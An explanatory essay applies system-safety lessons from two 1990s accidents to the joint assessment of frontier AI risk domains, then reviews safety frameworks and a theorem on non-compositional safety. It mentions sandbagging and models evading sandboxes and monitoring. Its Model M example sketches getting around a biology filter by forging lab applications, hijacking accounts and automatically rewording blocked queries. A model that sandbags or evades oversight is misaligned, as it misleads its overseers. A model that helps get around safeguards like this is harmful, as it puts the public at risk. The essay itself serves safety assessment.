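# Why separately safe AI risk domains need not make a safe model, and how to assess them jointly

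## Background: safe parts, unsafe systems and AI risk thresholds

Joint assessment of AI risk domains means judging whether an AI model is safe when one route to harm draws on several kinds of ability at once. The companies that build the most advanced models mostly assess one kind of harm at a time. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack, speed up AI research until no one can supervise it, or manipulate people on a large scale. They set a limit for each kind of harm and compare the test results with it. Even if a model stays within every limit, the results may not show what happens when someone combines two abilities, or when an ability in one area defeats a protection in another.

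Engineers faced this problem long before AI. System safety, the branch of engineering that deals with it, developed around American missile and aircraft programmes in the 1950s and 1960s. Its central claim is that accidents can arise from interactions among parts that each work as intended. The official inquiries into two accidents in the 1990s describe in unusual detail how this happens, though neither case fits the claim exactly.

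### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of losses, which are outcomes that the people responsible for a system have decided they cannot accept, such as deaths, poisoned land or a wrecked spacecraft. An engineer can establish a valve's reliability on a test bench but not its safety, because whether an open valve hurts anyone depends on what is in the pipe and who is at the other end.

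Reliability and safety do not imply each other. A railway signal that fails every week is unreliable, but if it shows red on any fault, it is safe and the trains run late. A valve that opens on every command is perfectly reliable, but it is unsafe if a command comes while a worker is inside the pipe. Better reliability can even make an accident worse. A tank with thicker walls bursts less often than a thin one, but at a higher pressure.

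*Introduction to System Safety* (2013), published in NASA's *ASK Magazine*, makes the same distinction, contrasting system safety's focus on managing hazards with an emphasis on eliminating component failures. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. For example, it is a hazard for a lander's engines to be off while it is still in the air, whether or not anything has broken.

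The distinction matters less in a simple machine, where most accidents start with a part that wears out or snaps, so better parts make the machine safer. This is less true of software, which does not wear out. A program does what its programmers wrote, and the trouble usually comes from wrong or missing requirements. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and a leading critic of the reliability approach, told the trade magazine Control that "accidents are occurring even though nothing failed".

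### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

NASA launched Mars Polar Lander on 3 January 1999 and lost it on 3 December, the day it reached Mars. The spacecraft turned its antenna away from Earth to enter the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA with Lockheed Martin Astronautics as prime contractor, appointed a review board. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) identifies a premature shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause, and its software chapter goes through the logic line by line.

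The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage on contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the flight software would cut them as soon as any one leg's sensor registered contact. To guard against stray signals, the software read each sensor 100 times a second and accepted a touchdown only after two positive readings in a row.

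At an altitude of about 1,500 metres, with the lander still hanging from its parachute, the legs swung out. The jolt made the sensors give a brief false touchdown signal. Engineers knew that the sensors behaved this way. In tests the false signal lasted, on average, between 5 and 33 milliseconds. With readings 10 milliseconds apart, a signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two positives in a row, and one of between 10 and 20 milliseconds might.

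The software was already reading the sensors at that point. A sudden jump in processor load had caused problems on earlier missions, so the system requirements called for sampling to start before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the load constant. When the software got its two positive readings, it set a stored variable for that leg to "true", and no code ever set it back to "false".

About a minute later, the radar measured a height of 40 metres and the software switched on its touchdown logic. It first checked for faulty sensors, since any sensor that showed contact at that height had to be wrong and would be ignored. But the jolt was long over, so the sensor correctly showed no contact and passed the check. The software then tested whether the stored variable was true, whether the sensor was healthy, and whether touchdown sensing was on. All three conditions held, so it shut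 down the engines. According to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* by John Casani (2000), who chaired the board, the lander would have been moving at about 13 metres per second when it lost thrust and would have struck the surface at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4.

The system requirements did contain a sentence that ruled this out by barring use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface (the project later changed the figure to 40). Engineers carried every requirement over into the software specification except that sentence. Unit tests check software against its specification, so none covered it, and it also dropped off the list for system testing. The team working on the next Mars lander later fixed the logic with a single line that resets the variable.

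The project had several chances to catch the error, and the way it missed them bears directly on how anyone should test a system made of separately tested parts:

- On 16 June 1997 a component test of the leg deployment showed the false signal. Two weeks later the software team walked through the touchdown code without considering it, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not in the room.
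- On 4 June 1998 technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running. An error in a wiring drawing meant that no sensor signal reached the software. They corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads, and the sensors registered contact. They did not repeat the deployment.
- Engineers tested the software against a sensor stuck permanently on. It passed, and JPL's board thought this had given the team some confidence. Nobody tested a sensor that came on briefly and went off again.
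- Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior specialists built a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to its possible causes. It included a premature touchdown signal. As JPL reports, the contractor's description of the software design and testing left the team with no concerns.

The flaw was discovered after the loss, when a test engineer working on the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised that the engines shut down anyway.

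Almost everything here met its specification. The legs deployed, the sensors gave the signal engineers expected, and the code satisfied the written software requirements. The loss came from combining three reasonable decisions: sampling early to spare the processor, remembering a touchdown once two readings agreed, and checking a sensor's health only at the moment of use. Removing any one of them would have made the false signal harmless.

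Whether the software "worked" depends on which document it is judged against. Casani told Congress that the software was meant to ignore early touchdown signals and "was not properly implemented". A separate review, NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* (2000), found no software requirement to clear spurious signals. Both can be right, since the code broke the system requirement but met the software specification that engineers had derived from it. The accident therefore did involve a mistake, but no check on a single part could have found it, because the mistake was a mismatch between the two documents.

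The cause also remains an inference. To save money, the project had left out radio data from the descent, and the board listed six other failure modes it could not exclude. But it ran the deployment twice more on the next lander's legs, at Martian temperatures. One of the three legs gave a long enough false signal in the first run and two did in the second, and the board judged there was little doubt.

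### The Black Hawk shootdown, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to the same operation, Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish civilians and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, describes the events in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), its review of the military's investigation.

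Each part of the operation had a routine that suited its own work. Fighters entered the zone first each day and swept it with radar, and no other aircraft was supposed to enter until they had finished. A radar plane called an AWACS circled over Turkey to direct traffic and identify unknown aircraft. The Black Hawks carried people and supplies to Kurdish villages and often started from Zakhu, a town inside the zone. The aircrews' daily schedule gave flying times for the other aircraft but listed the helicopters only "as required", because their timetable was too uncertain to fix in advance.

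That morning the helicopters left Zakhu and flew deeper into the zone while the two F-15s were sweeping it. The AWACS crew knew about the helicopters, but the F-15 pilots did not. The pilots found two unknown contacts on radar, tried unsuccessfully to identify them electronically, and reported them to the AWACS twice. Nobody on the AWACS told them that friendly helicopters were in the area, although the crew had access to electronic information that showed friendly aircraft near those contacts. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and heard none of this, so they could not speak up. The F-15 pilots then made the visual check that the rules required, with one pass each. The investigating board judged that they were probably too fast, too high and too far away to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks, which had fuel tanks on stub wings, for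 Iraqi Hinds, which carry weapons in the same place. His wingman had been unable to confirm this but did not say so, and each pilot fired one missile.

Much of what happened followed procedure, but not all of it. The helicopters were on an assigned mission. The pilots who fired on them attempted electronic and then visual identification, in the right order. The missiles, radios and radar worked as their makers intended. The loss came from the interaction between an Army routine and an Air Force routine that nobody had coordinated, so the only crew that knew where the helicopters were never told the crew about to shoot.

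GAO's review complicates this account because the pilots broke a written rule they had read. It told them to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS with authority to stop an engagement. About a week earlier, after F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off an intercept, the operation's director of air operations had told the fighter detachment's representative that this officer had the final say. The original board left the breach out of its report because the officer was listening to the radio exchange and did not step in. He testified that he was still working out a plan and had no idea the pilots would react so quickly. A special Air Force task force emphasized two breakdowns in individual performance, one by the AWACS crew and one by the pilots.

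So people did fail here, unlike the lander's sensors. But the system had nothing to stop one group's error from killing people. If the schedule had included the helicopters' flight times, a hurried visual pass would have mattered much less. Commanders added those times within 24 hours of the shootdown, a simple fix for a gap that neither service was responsible for.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

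In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that disasters are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see or understand. It has tight coupling when there is no slack, so that steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order and nobody has time to stop and think. On his account, small failures in such a system will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw and lead to disaster before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the others. He concluded that society should do without a few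 technologies, including nuclear power.

The lander fits his scheme closely. The people who worked on the early sampling or the stored variable could not see how the two interacted, and no one could intervene when the lander was 40 metres up. The shootdown fits less neatly. Officials told GAO that they had written the reporting rule to slow encounters down and give headquarters time to check. The rule gave the system slack, which the pilots lost by rushing.

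A group of researchers that began at Berkeley in the 1980s, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations run dangerous and complicated operations for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which they called high-reliability organisations. In their account, leaders in these organisations put safety ahead of output, people check each other's work, those closest to a problem may act on it without waiting for permission, and everyone takes near misses seriously. If they are right, complex and tightly coupled systems need good management but don't have to be abandoned.

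Leveson disagrees with both camps. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) lists narrow definitions, ambiguous key concepts and a confusion of reliability with safety among the weaknesses of the debate. Her main complaint about Perrow is that he considers essentially one engineering remedy, redundancy (spare parts and backup systems). He is right that redundancy adds complexity and can tempt people into taking more risk. But engineers can also remove the hazard, simplify the design, add slack, or give up some performance, and his argument that accidents are inevitable leaves out these options.

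She argues against the Berkeley group that reliability is different from safety, because an organisation can be excellent at carrying out unsafe procedures. Some of the group's best cases are also easier than they look. Air traffic control, for example, has slack designed into it, since controllers keep aircraft miles apart. Quick decisions by the people closest to the problem can also be the wrong remedy when the danger lies in what those people cannot see, as it did for the F-15 pilots. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) therefore argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the group's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

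Leveson's own theory, set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats safety as a problem of control. It starts from safety constraints, which state what the system must never do. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on her work from the blog Understanding Society, gives the example that MIC, the chemical whose leak killed thousands of people at the Bhopal pesticide plant in India, must never come into contact with water. The control structure consists of the people, rules and mechanisms that enforce such constraints, and the commands and feedback that pass between them. An accident happens when this structure fails to enforce a constraint. A broken part is one possible cause. Another is a command that is carried out perfectly but based on a wrong picture of the situation. The lander's software had a variable indicating that the lander was on the ground when it was 40 metres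 up, and the F-15 pilots believed there were no friendly helicopters in the area. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method based on this theory, looks for unsafe control as well as failed parts.

After any accident, people can name a constraint that somebody should have enforced, so Leveson's theory is useful only if they can find the dangerous interaction beforehand. Leveson herself criticises the habit of learning only from crashes, which she calls "fly-fix-fly". The lander gives mixed evidence on whether people can find such interactions in time. Specialists listed the premature touchdown signal before the landing, which we would not expect from Perrow's account, and repeating one botched test might well have exposed the flaw. But they then accepted a description of the software instead of a demonstration, under a budget that had the development staff working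 60-hour weeks. This evidence favours Leveson on what engineers can find, but Perrow's doubts about whether an organisation short of time and money will act on it are harder to dismiss.

### Terms used for AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability available at the time, so a frontier model of two years ago may be unremarkable today. General-purpose means that a single model, trained on a very broad mix of material, can write software, answer questions about chemistry and compose a persuasive letter. Developers don't add these abilities one at a time, and they learn how strong many of them are only by testing the finished model.

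A risk domain is a category of severe harm that a developer assesses on its own, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. The comparison with the lander is inexact, because a landing leg is a separate physical part, whereas a risk domain is a division that assessors make, and one set of trained parameters underlies a model's abilities in all of them. In the AI case, the separate assessments and the protections that rest on them can each pass inspection and still fail together. If anything, interaction is more likely in a model than in a lander, because nothing in the model keeps its knowledge of biology apart from its skill with computers.

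A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in one domain at which the developer commits to stronger protection or to a halt. A biology threshold might be the point at which a model gives real help to a person with basic scientific training who is trying to make a known biological weapon. Testers check whether a model has reached the threshold with exam-style questions, practical tasks, probing by experts, and sometimes trials that compare people with and without the model. If they conclude that it has not, the developer proceeds with its ordinary precautions.

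A safeguard makes a model's abilities less likely to cause harm. Examples are filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model, monitoring that flags suspicious accounts, and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. The distinction between reliability and safety also applies to safeguards. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests may meet its specification, but how much it protects depends on how many times an attacker can try and whether anyone notices the attempts.

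A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Nuclear, rail and offshore oil operators have written them for decades, and AI developers and government institutes have begun to adapt them. The author states a top claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and gives evidence for each. For a frontier model, the top claim might be that the model does not give dangerous help with biological weapons, or that releasing it is acceptably safe overall. An author who claims overall safety must also argue that the smaller claims together leave no gaps.

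## What a set of passed thresholds does and does not show

The developer of a new model has usually tested it under its frontier safety framework, a published policy on severe risks, and can give an assessor a verdict for each risk domain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Whether a pass in every domain shows that the model is safe depends on how it passed in each one and on what the testers in each domain assumed about the others.

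### Two ways to pass

A model that passes by staying below a threshold is judged to lack the ability the threshold describes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release, because it "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to serious harm. That judgment does not depend on any special safeguard working.

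A safeguarded pass is a judgment that the model has or may have the ability, but that safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first send test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders. If the scores stay below levels that staff set beforehand, the group may conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend nothing further. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the planned release could lead to the harm, the safeguards against each, their effectiveness, and the remaining risk.

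In practice the two kinds of verdict can be hard to tell apart. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work. By contrast, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, states that OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. An assessor should therefore ask how firm each verdict is as well as which kind it is.

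The distinction still matters because the two passes can turn out wrong for different reasons. A below-threshold pass is wrong if the testers underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a finished model. A safeguarded pass can turn out wrong even if every measurement was right, because somebody may get around the safeguards.

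In real releases, a model may pass some domains without safeguards and others only with them, as in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta found that, before safeguards, the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold in some domains but stayed at "moderate or lower" in loss of control (the risk that people can no longer direct or stop a model). Meta then added safeguards that, by its own testing, brought the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every domain, and wrote that it "therefore" released the model. The assessor has to check this step from a set of domain verdicts to a verdict on the whole model.

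### What each pass takes for granted

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in cyber if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model that passes by staying below this threshold may still be quite good at helping one person steal one password. That hardly matters for the risk of large-scale cyberattack, but it matters a great deal if the password belongs to a customer with special access to the model's biology capabilities.

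So the verdict answers a question about severe harm in its own domain, and it holds under assumptions that the testers may never have written down:

- The attacker's plan is mostly a cyber plan, and the damage comes from the cyberattack itself.
- Nobody in another domain is counting on the model's cyber skill being close to zero. The threshold sits far above zero, so a pass leaves a wide range of useful ability.
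- The model did its best in the tests. OpenAI calls the contrary "sandbagging", meaning that a model performs differently under evaluation than in real use, and its proposed response is either a test method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate. If a model can sandbag, every below-threshold pass becomes doubtful at once, whatever the domain.

A pass that relies on safeguards depends more on the other domains. OpenAI groups its safeguards against malicious users under three claims and separately requires security controls. If the domain is biology, each of these depends on an ability that another team measures.

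The first claim is robustness: a user cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists attempts to trick it. This claim is weaker if attackers can automate the search for tricks, and a model that writes decent machine-learning code can help them do so. The second is monitoring, which has to catch a malicious user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. A user who can create or steal accounts faster than reviewers close them may well evade it. The third is trust-based access, the claim that the people given the ability will not use it to cause that harm, which depends on the company's skill at spotting impostors. Other controls are meant to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, its trained parameters. Google DeepMind points out that anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards altogether.

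A biology verdict of this kind therefore depends on claims about what the model can do in cyber, manipulation and AI research. The passes in those domains don't establish these claims, because the evaluations there addressed different questions. The cyber team asked whether the model could help cause a severe cyberattack, while the biology team needs to know whether it could help someone get past a login page.

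A model that falls below the threshold in every domain is simpler to reason about, because its safety does not depend on special safeguards against a known danger. The remaining problem is that it could give modest help at many steps of a plan, and that help could add up.

### What plays the part of a component

Risk domains divide the assessment rather than the model, so every biology test already runs on the whole model. The nearest thing to a component is a domain verdict together with its basis, which is the threat model (an account of who might cause the harm and how), the tests and any safeguards the pass relies on.

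The engineering analogy works best for safeguards. Filters, account checks and weight security are separate, often the work of separate teams, and they can interact in the way the Army's helicopter timetable interacted with the Air Force's radar sweep. For example, vetting staff may correctly approve a real laboratory, and someone may then take over its account.

A developer that turns "this model must not contribute to mass deaths" into a handful of thresholds can also lose part of the requirement, as the lander's engineers lost one of theirs. The thresholds will miss any combined pathway that appears in no domain's threat model, and more testing within the domains will not reveal it.

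The analogy is weaker in other respects. A good sensor does something, but a below-threshold result records that a model cannot do something, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a missing ability to "work as intended". Better general reasoning may also raise a model's capabilities in several domains at once, whereas a better landing leg does not improve the software. A model may also face attackers, which the lander did not, and they will look for a dangerous combination of capabilities and can keep trying.

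Finding the lander's flaw required testing the assembled parts. A model needs no assembly, so on the first day of testing an assessor can give it a task that spans two domains.

### How four companies handle the overlap

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four risk categories (cyber, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy) and acknowledged that they were "likely to interact with each other". OpenAI had divided the risks this way partly for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the list short. Separate categories also let specialists build their own tests and allowed narrower fixes.

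OpenAI chose a rule under which a rise in any single category would trigger action, without waiting for the others. Abilities need not improve at the same rate, so waiting for all of them would have been reckless. But the rule is not triggered when two categories both sit just under a threshold, and OpenAI would deploy a model that scored "medium" in all four. OpenAI described the categories as "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, which implies that the thresholds are low enough. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed this soon after the release, raising the concern that a system could "very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category". The concern was about thresholds being too high, not about interaction between categories, but such interaction is one obvious way this could happen.

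The current frameworks differ in which domains they cover and how they combine them. Meta announced the present version of its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) and set out the domains in the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Company and version | Domains with a threshold | How the domains come together |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Names one route by which strong cyber skill could defeat safeguards against every other risk |
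| Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Include chemical and biological weapons, and AI research | Risk Reports that estimate risk across all deployed models |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation (exploratory); AI research and misalignment | Treats AI research ability as a risk factor that cuts across several pathways |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Chemical and biological; cyber; loss of control | Muse Spark 1.1 went out once every domain was at "moderate or lower" |

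OpenAI's provision is the most explicit. Beside its High cyber threshold, it warns that a model able to get past sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments for running models safely) and monitoring, if it can also act on its own for long stretches, could compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". OpenAI adds that if a model is High or Critical in any category, the argument for its safeguards may have to hold up against any ability or tendency to undermine safeguards that testers have found. This comes close to joint assessment, but OpenAI lists it as a potential response rather than a firm requirement, and it covers a model that attacks its own safeguards, not an outsider who uses the model's ordinary skills to attack them.

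Google DeepMind writes that the safeguards in its framework are those needed to make a model acceptable "relative just to the specific" capability level it has reached, though other considerations may lead the company to do more. Its security advice is stricter for AI research, because a model that speeds up AI development could help a thief reach other dangerous abilities. On a scale of weight security from RAND, the research organisation, it recommends roughly level 2 for models that reach its weapons, cyber or manipulation levels, level 3 for those that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that could replace whole research teams.

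Anthropic's Risk Reports add up risk across models, which is useful because attackers can use more than one. But this total does not necessarily include risks that combine domains. A report could add up the biology risk of five models and still leave out a biological attack plan that needs a little hacking.

It also matters who makes the decision, because assessing a pathway between two domains requires someone whose job covers both. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group sees the results for every category, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group is therefore well placed to assess domains jointly, though its formal task is to judge whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk "associated" with a given threshold. A commenter under the post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* read the October 2024 version as leaving below-threshold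 verdicts to Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside review of Risk Reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of vagueness was common. It scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The frameworks often left unclear who had the final say, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks outside their predefined categories, where a combined pathway lies. The scores measure written commitments, not practice, and they predate the 2026 versions in the table.

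### Threat models that already reach across domains

These domains overlap. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of an attack, from ideation to release, and check whether the model can work directly with other tools, for example to order materials online, which is not a purely biological skill. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction, covers a cyberattack that includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", meaning tricking people into giving up access or information. The biology threshold is also broad. It covers meaningful help to a novice towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021, and on a literal reading that would include help with breaking into a supplier's computer.

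When a threat model is this wide, the assessor should give it credit for its breadth and check whether the tests are equally wide. OpenAI describes the biology category as help with research, development, skill-building and laboratory work, so specialists will naturally look there. Reading the threat model literally, so that it also covers the break-in, helps only if somebody has tested the break-in.

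Some definitions deliberately exclude skills covered by other risk domains. OpenAI defines autonomous replication as a model's ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources without using abilities from its tracked categories. This avoids counting the same skill twice. But a model that needs moderate hacking to keep itself running does not meet the definition, and may not reach the cyber threshold either.

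### Steps without a threshold

A threshold comes with a test, a trigger for action and usually a team that owns the result. When a company drops a threshold, it loses these for every pathway with a step in that domain.

Persuasion at OpenAI is the clearest case. In 2023 OpenAI tested deception and social engineering under that heading. It reasoned that even a model of "medium" persuasiveness could serve as a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for scams and targeted phishing. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it judged that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying,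 and investigations of misuse.

The reasoning is sound for persuasion as a harm in itself, but much weaker for persuasion as a step towards another harm. Deceiving one clerk is not a catastrophe, though that clerk may control access to something dangerous, and limits on campaigning do little to prevent such deception.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back as one of four risk categories in its legal-compliance framework, but without a detailed scale like the others have. It says that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind has a manipulation threshold, which it calls exploratory, for models that can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result. A model could fall well short of this threshold and still fool the clerk.

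Anthropic's position on cyber is less clear. It may not have had a cyber threshold even before it completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the October 2024 version as saying only that cyber operations "require significant investigation". Anthropic's public log of changes, which runs to May 2026, describes revisions to thresholds for weapons and AI research but mentions no cyber threshold. Anthropic may still test cyber skills closely, but if a domain has no threshold, the assessor has neither kind of pass for it and should record a blank. Blanks are easy to miss because a summary that reads "three domains, three passes" leaves out the fourth domain.

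### Reading a release in late 2026

The link between cyber skill and other safeguards is no longer hypothetical. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model called Astra came near the Critical cyber threshold, the higher of the company's two. Much of the old framework dated from 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

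OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a model at this level, and it discusses resistance to cyber abuse along with alignment and monitoring. If the same model passes in another domain because of its safeguards, an assessor also needs to know whether the people who tested those safeguards assumed an attacker with Astra's help. OpenAI says strong cyber skill can endanger the control of every other risk, so tests that assumed an unaided attacker would show little about whether the safeguards are adequate.

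Readers can check the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, to see whether the developer tested across domains. Separate chapters on biology and cyber, however thorough, are not a cross-domain test. Such a test might give the model a task with both a cyber step and a biology step, or let the people attacking the biology filter use the model as their assistant.

### An example to carry forward

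Imagine a company about to release a general-purpose model, Model M, with four domain verdicts.

M's pass in biology depends on safeguards, because tests showed that M could give real help to a novice trying to make a known weapon. A filter blocks such requests, staff review accounts that the monitoring system flags, and strong security protects the weights. Approved research laboratories can apply for accounts with a looser filter, because their legitimate work would often trigger the standard one.

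M passes in the other three domains because its capabilities are below the thresholds. In cyber, it cannot attack a well-defended network on its own, though it programs well and can explain known weaknesses. In manipulation, it changes people's opinions no more than an ordinary human writer, though its letters are fluent and convincing. In AI research, it does not speed up the company's progress much, though it writes routine machine-learning code without trouble.

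Someone with a little biology training who wants the help that the filter blocks could try to get it by using M's abilities in other domains. They could pretend to run a small laboratory and ask M to draft the application, the supporting letters and the replies to the vetting team's questions. If the application fails, M's cyber skills might help them take over the account of a laboratory that already has approval. M could also write a program that rewords a blocked question thousands of times until one version gets through.

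All four verdicts may be correct. The biology team used applications that colleagues had written by hand to check that its vetting staff turn away implausible applicants. The manipulation team measured how far M could shift people's opinions in long conversations. Neither team had M write the applications.

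## Working out whether separate thresholds cover a combined pathway

An outsider who wants the biology help that Model M's filter blocks must succeed at several steps in a row, and the attempt fails if any one of them does. For example, to use the account of a laboratory that already has the looser filter, they must trick an employee into giving up login details, get past the account's remaining checks, and obtain the help before a reviewer notices and closes the account.

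The chance of success is therefore the chance of tricking the employee, times the chance of passing the checks once the employee is tricked, times the chance of getting past the reviewer once both earlier steps have succeeded. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as each chance is calculated only from attempts that reached that step.

M has passed in all four domains. We can use logic to determine whether abilities that are harmless separately can lead to the harm when combined, then arithmetic to calculate how much M raises the chance of that harm.

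### Safe separately, unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a compact version of the logic. The paper is about AI agents that combine software tools, but its reasoning also applies to risk domains. Cosimo Spera works at Minerva CQ, a customer-service AI company, and a provisional patent covers his method.

The method starts with a list of capabilities and a list of rules. Under each rule, anyone who has all the input capabilities also gains the output capabilities. The closure of a set of capabilities is that set plus everything its holder can reach by applying the rules until they add nothing new.

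His running example is a program that books trips. It starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. Understanding the request unlocks a flight search, a hotel search and a visa check. The profile and the two searches together unlock price comparison, and a price plus a visa clearance unlocks booking the flight. After five rounds the program has all twelve capabilities. The calculation is quick because a computer only has to track how many inputs each rule still lacks and add the rule's outputs once it lacks none. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule list.

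Spera then marks some capabilities as forbidden and calls a set safe if its closure contains none of them. His counterexample uses only three capabilities, u1, u2 and f. The forbidden one is f, and the only rule is that u1 and u2 together give f.

- The closure of {u1} is {u1}, which is safe.
- The closure of {u2} is {u2}, which is also safe.
- The closure of {u1, u2} is {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe.

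For Model M, u1 could be writing a message that fools laboratory staff, u2 getting past a login check, and f obtaining the blocked help. Spera describes two separate agents that become dangerous when combined, but M already has both abilities, which are separate only in the assessment.

The problem arises only because some rules have more than one input. If every rule had a single input, anything reachable from the two sets together would be reachable from one of them alone, so checking each set separately would be enough.

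Spera's theorem shows that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, but it leaves open whether a particular system contains such a pair. It therefore doesn't prove his broader conclusion that any design relying solely on guarantees about its components is "structurally incomplete". In the three-capability example, someone who checked each agent separately could have kept the system safe by forbidding u1, but this would also have denied u1 to everyone who never meant to combine it with anything.

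Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is established and claims novelty only for applying it to AI capabilities. He took closure from 1993 work by Giorgio Gallo and colleagues on directed hypergraphs, networks whose links can have several starting points. He traces the connection with "if all of these, then that" rules to a 1976 paper by Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski. In a follow-up from the same month, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), he argues that the whole framework is equivalent to a simple fragment of Datalog, a long-established database language, and so needs no new computational theory.

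Spera claims that assume-guarantee reasoning, an established engineering method in which engineers verify each component under stated assumptions about its surroundings, cannot prevent the failure because both components are correct. That seems too strong. An engineer could include "nothing else in the system supplies u2" among the assumptions behind u1, and anyone who combined the two would then be breaking a written condition. But somebody has to think of writing it, and M's domain teams may never have written their assumptions down.

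### How often a task needs two things at once

The theorem matters little in practice if rules with several inputs are rare. Spera looked for such rules in 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks for tool-using AI agents, 500 from ToolBench and 400 from TaskBench. A program flagged a task if some step needed several earlier results together and no single one was enough. It flagged 47.4% of the ToolBench tasks and 36.5% of the TaskBench tasks, or 42.6% overall (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%).

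Two people also labelled a tenth of the tasks by hand. On the ToolBench sample, they agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.81. This suggests that people can apply the definition consistently, but it is weaker evidence that the program applied it correctly. Spera accepts that the program may have systematically counted too many or too few. TaskBench allows a firmer check because it includes its own record of which tools depend on which, but the same team ran the same procedure on both benchmarks. Spera plans to repeat the count on AgentBench and Gorilla, for which other researchers have documented the dependencies, but lists those results as pending.

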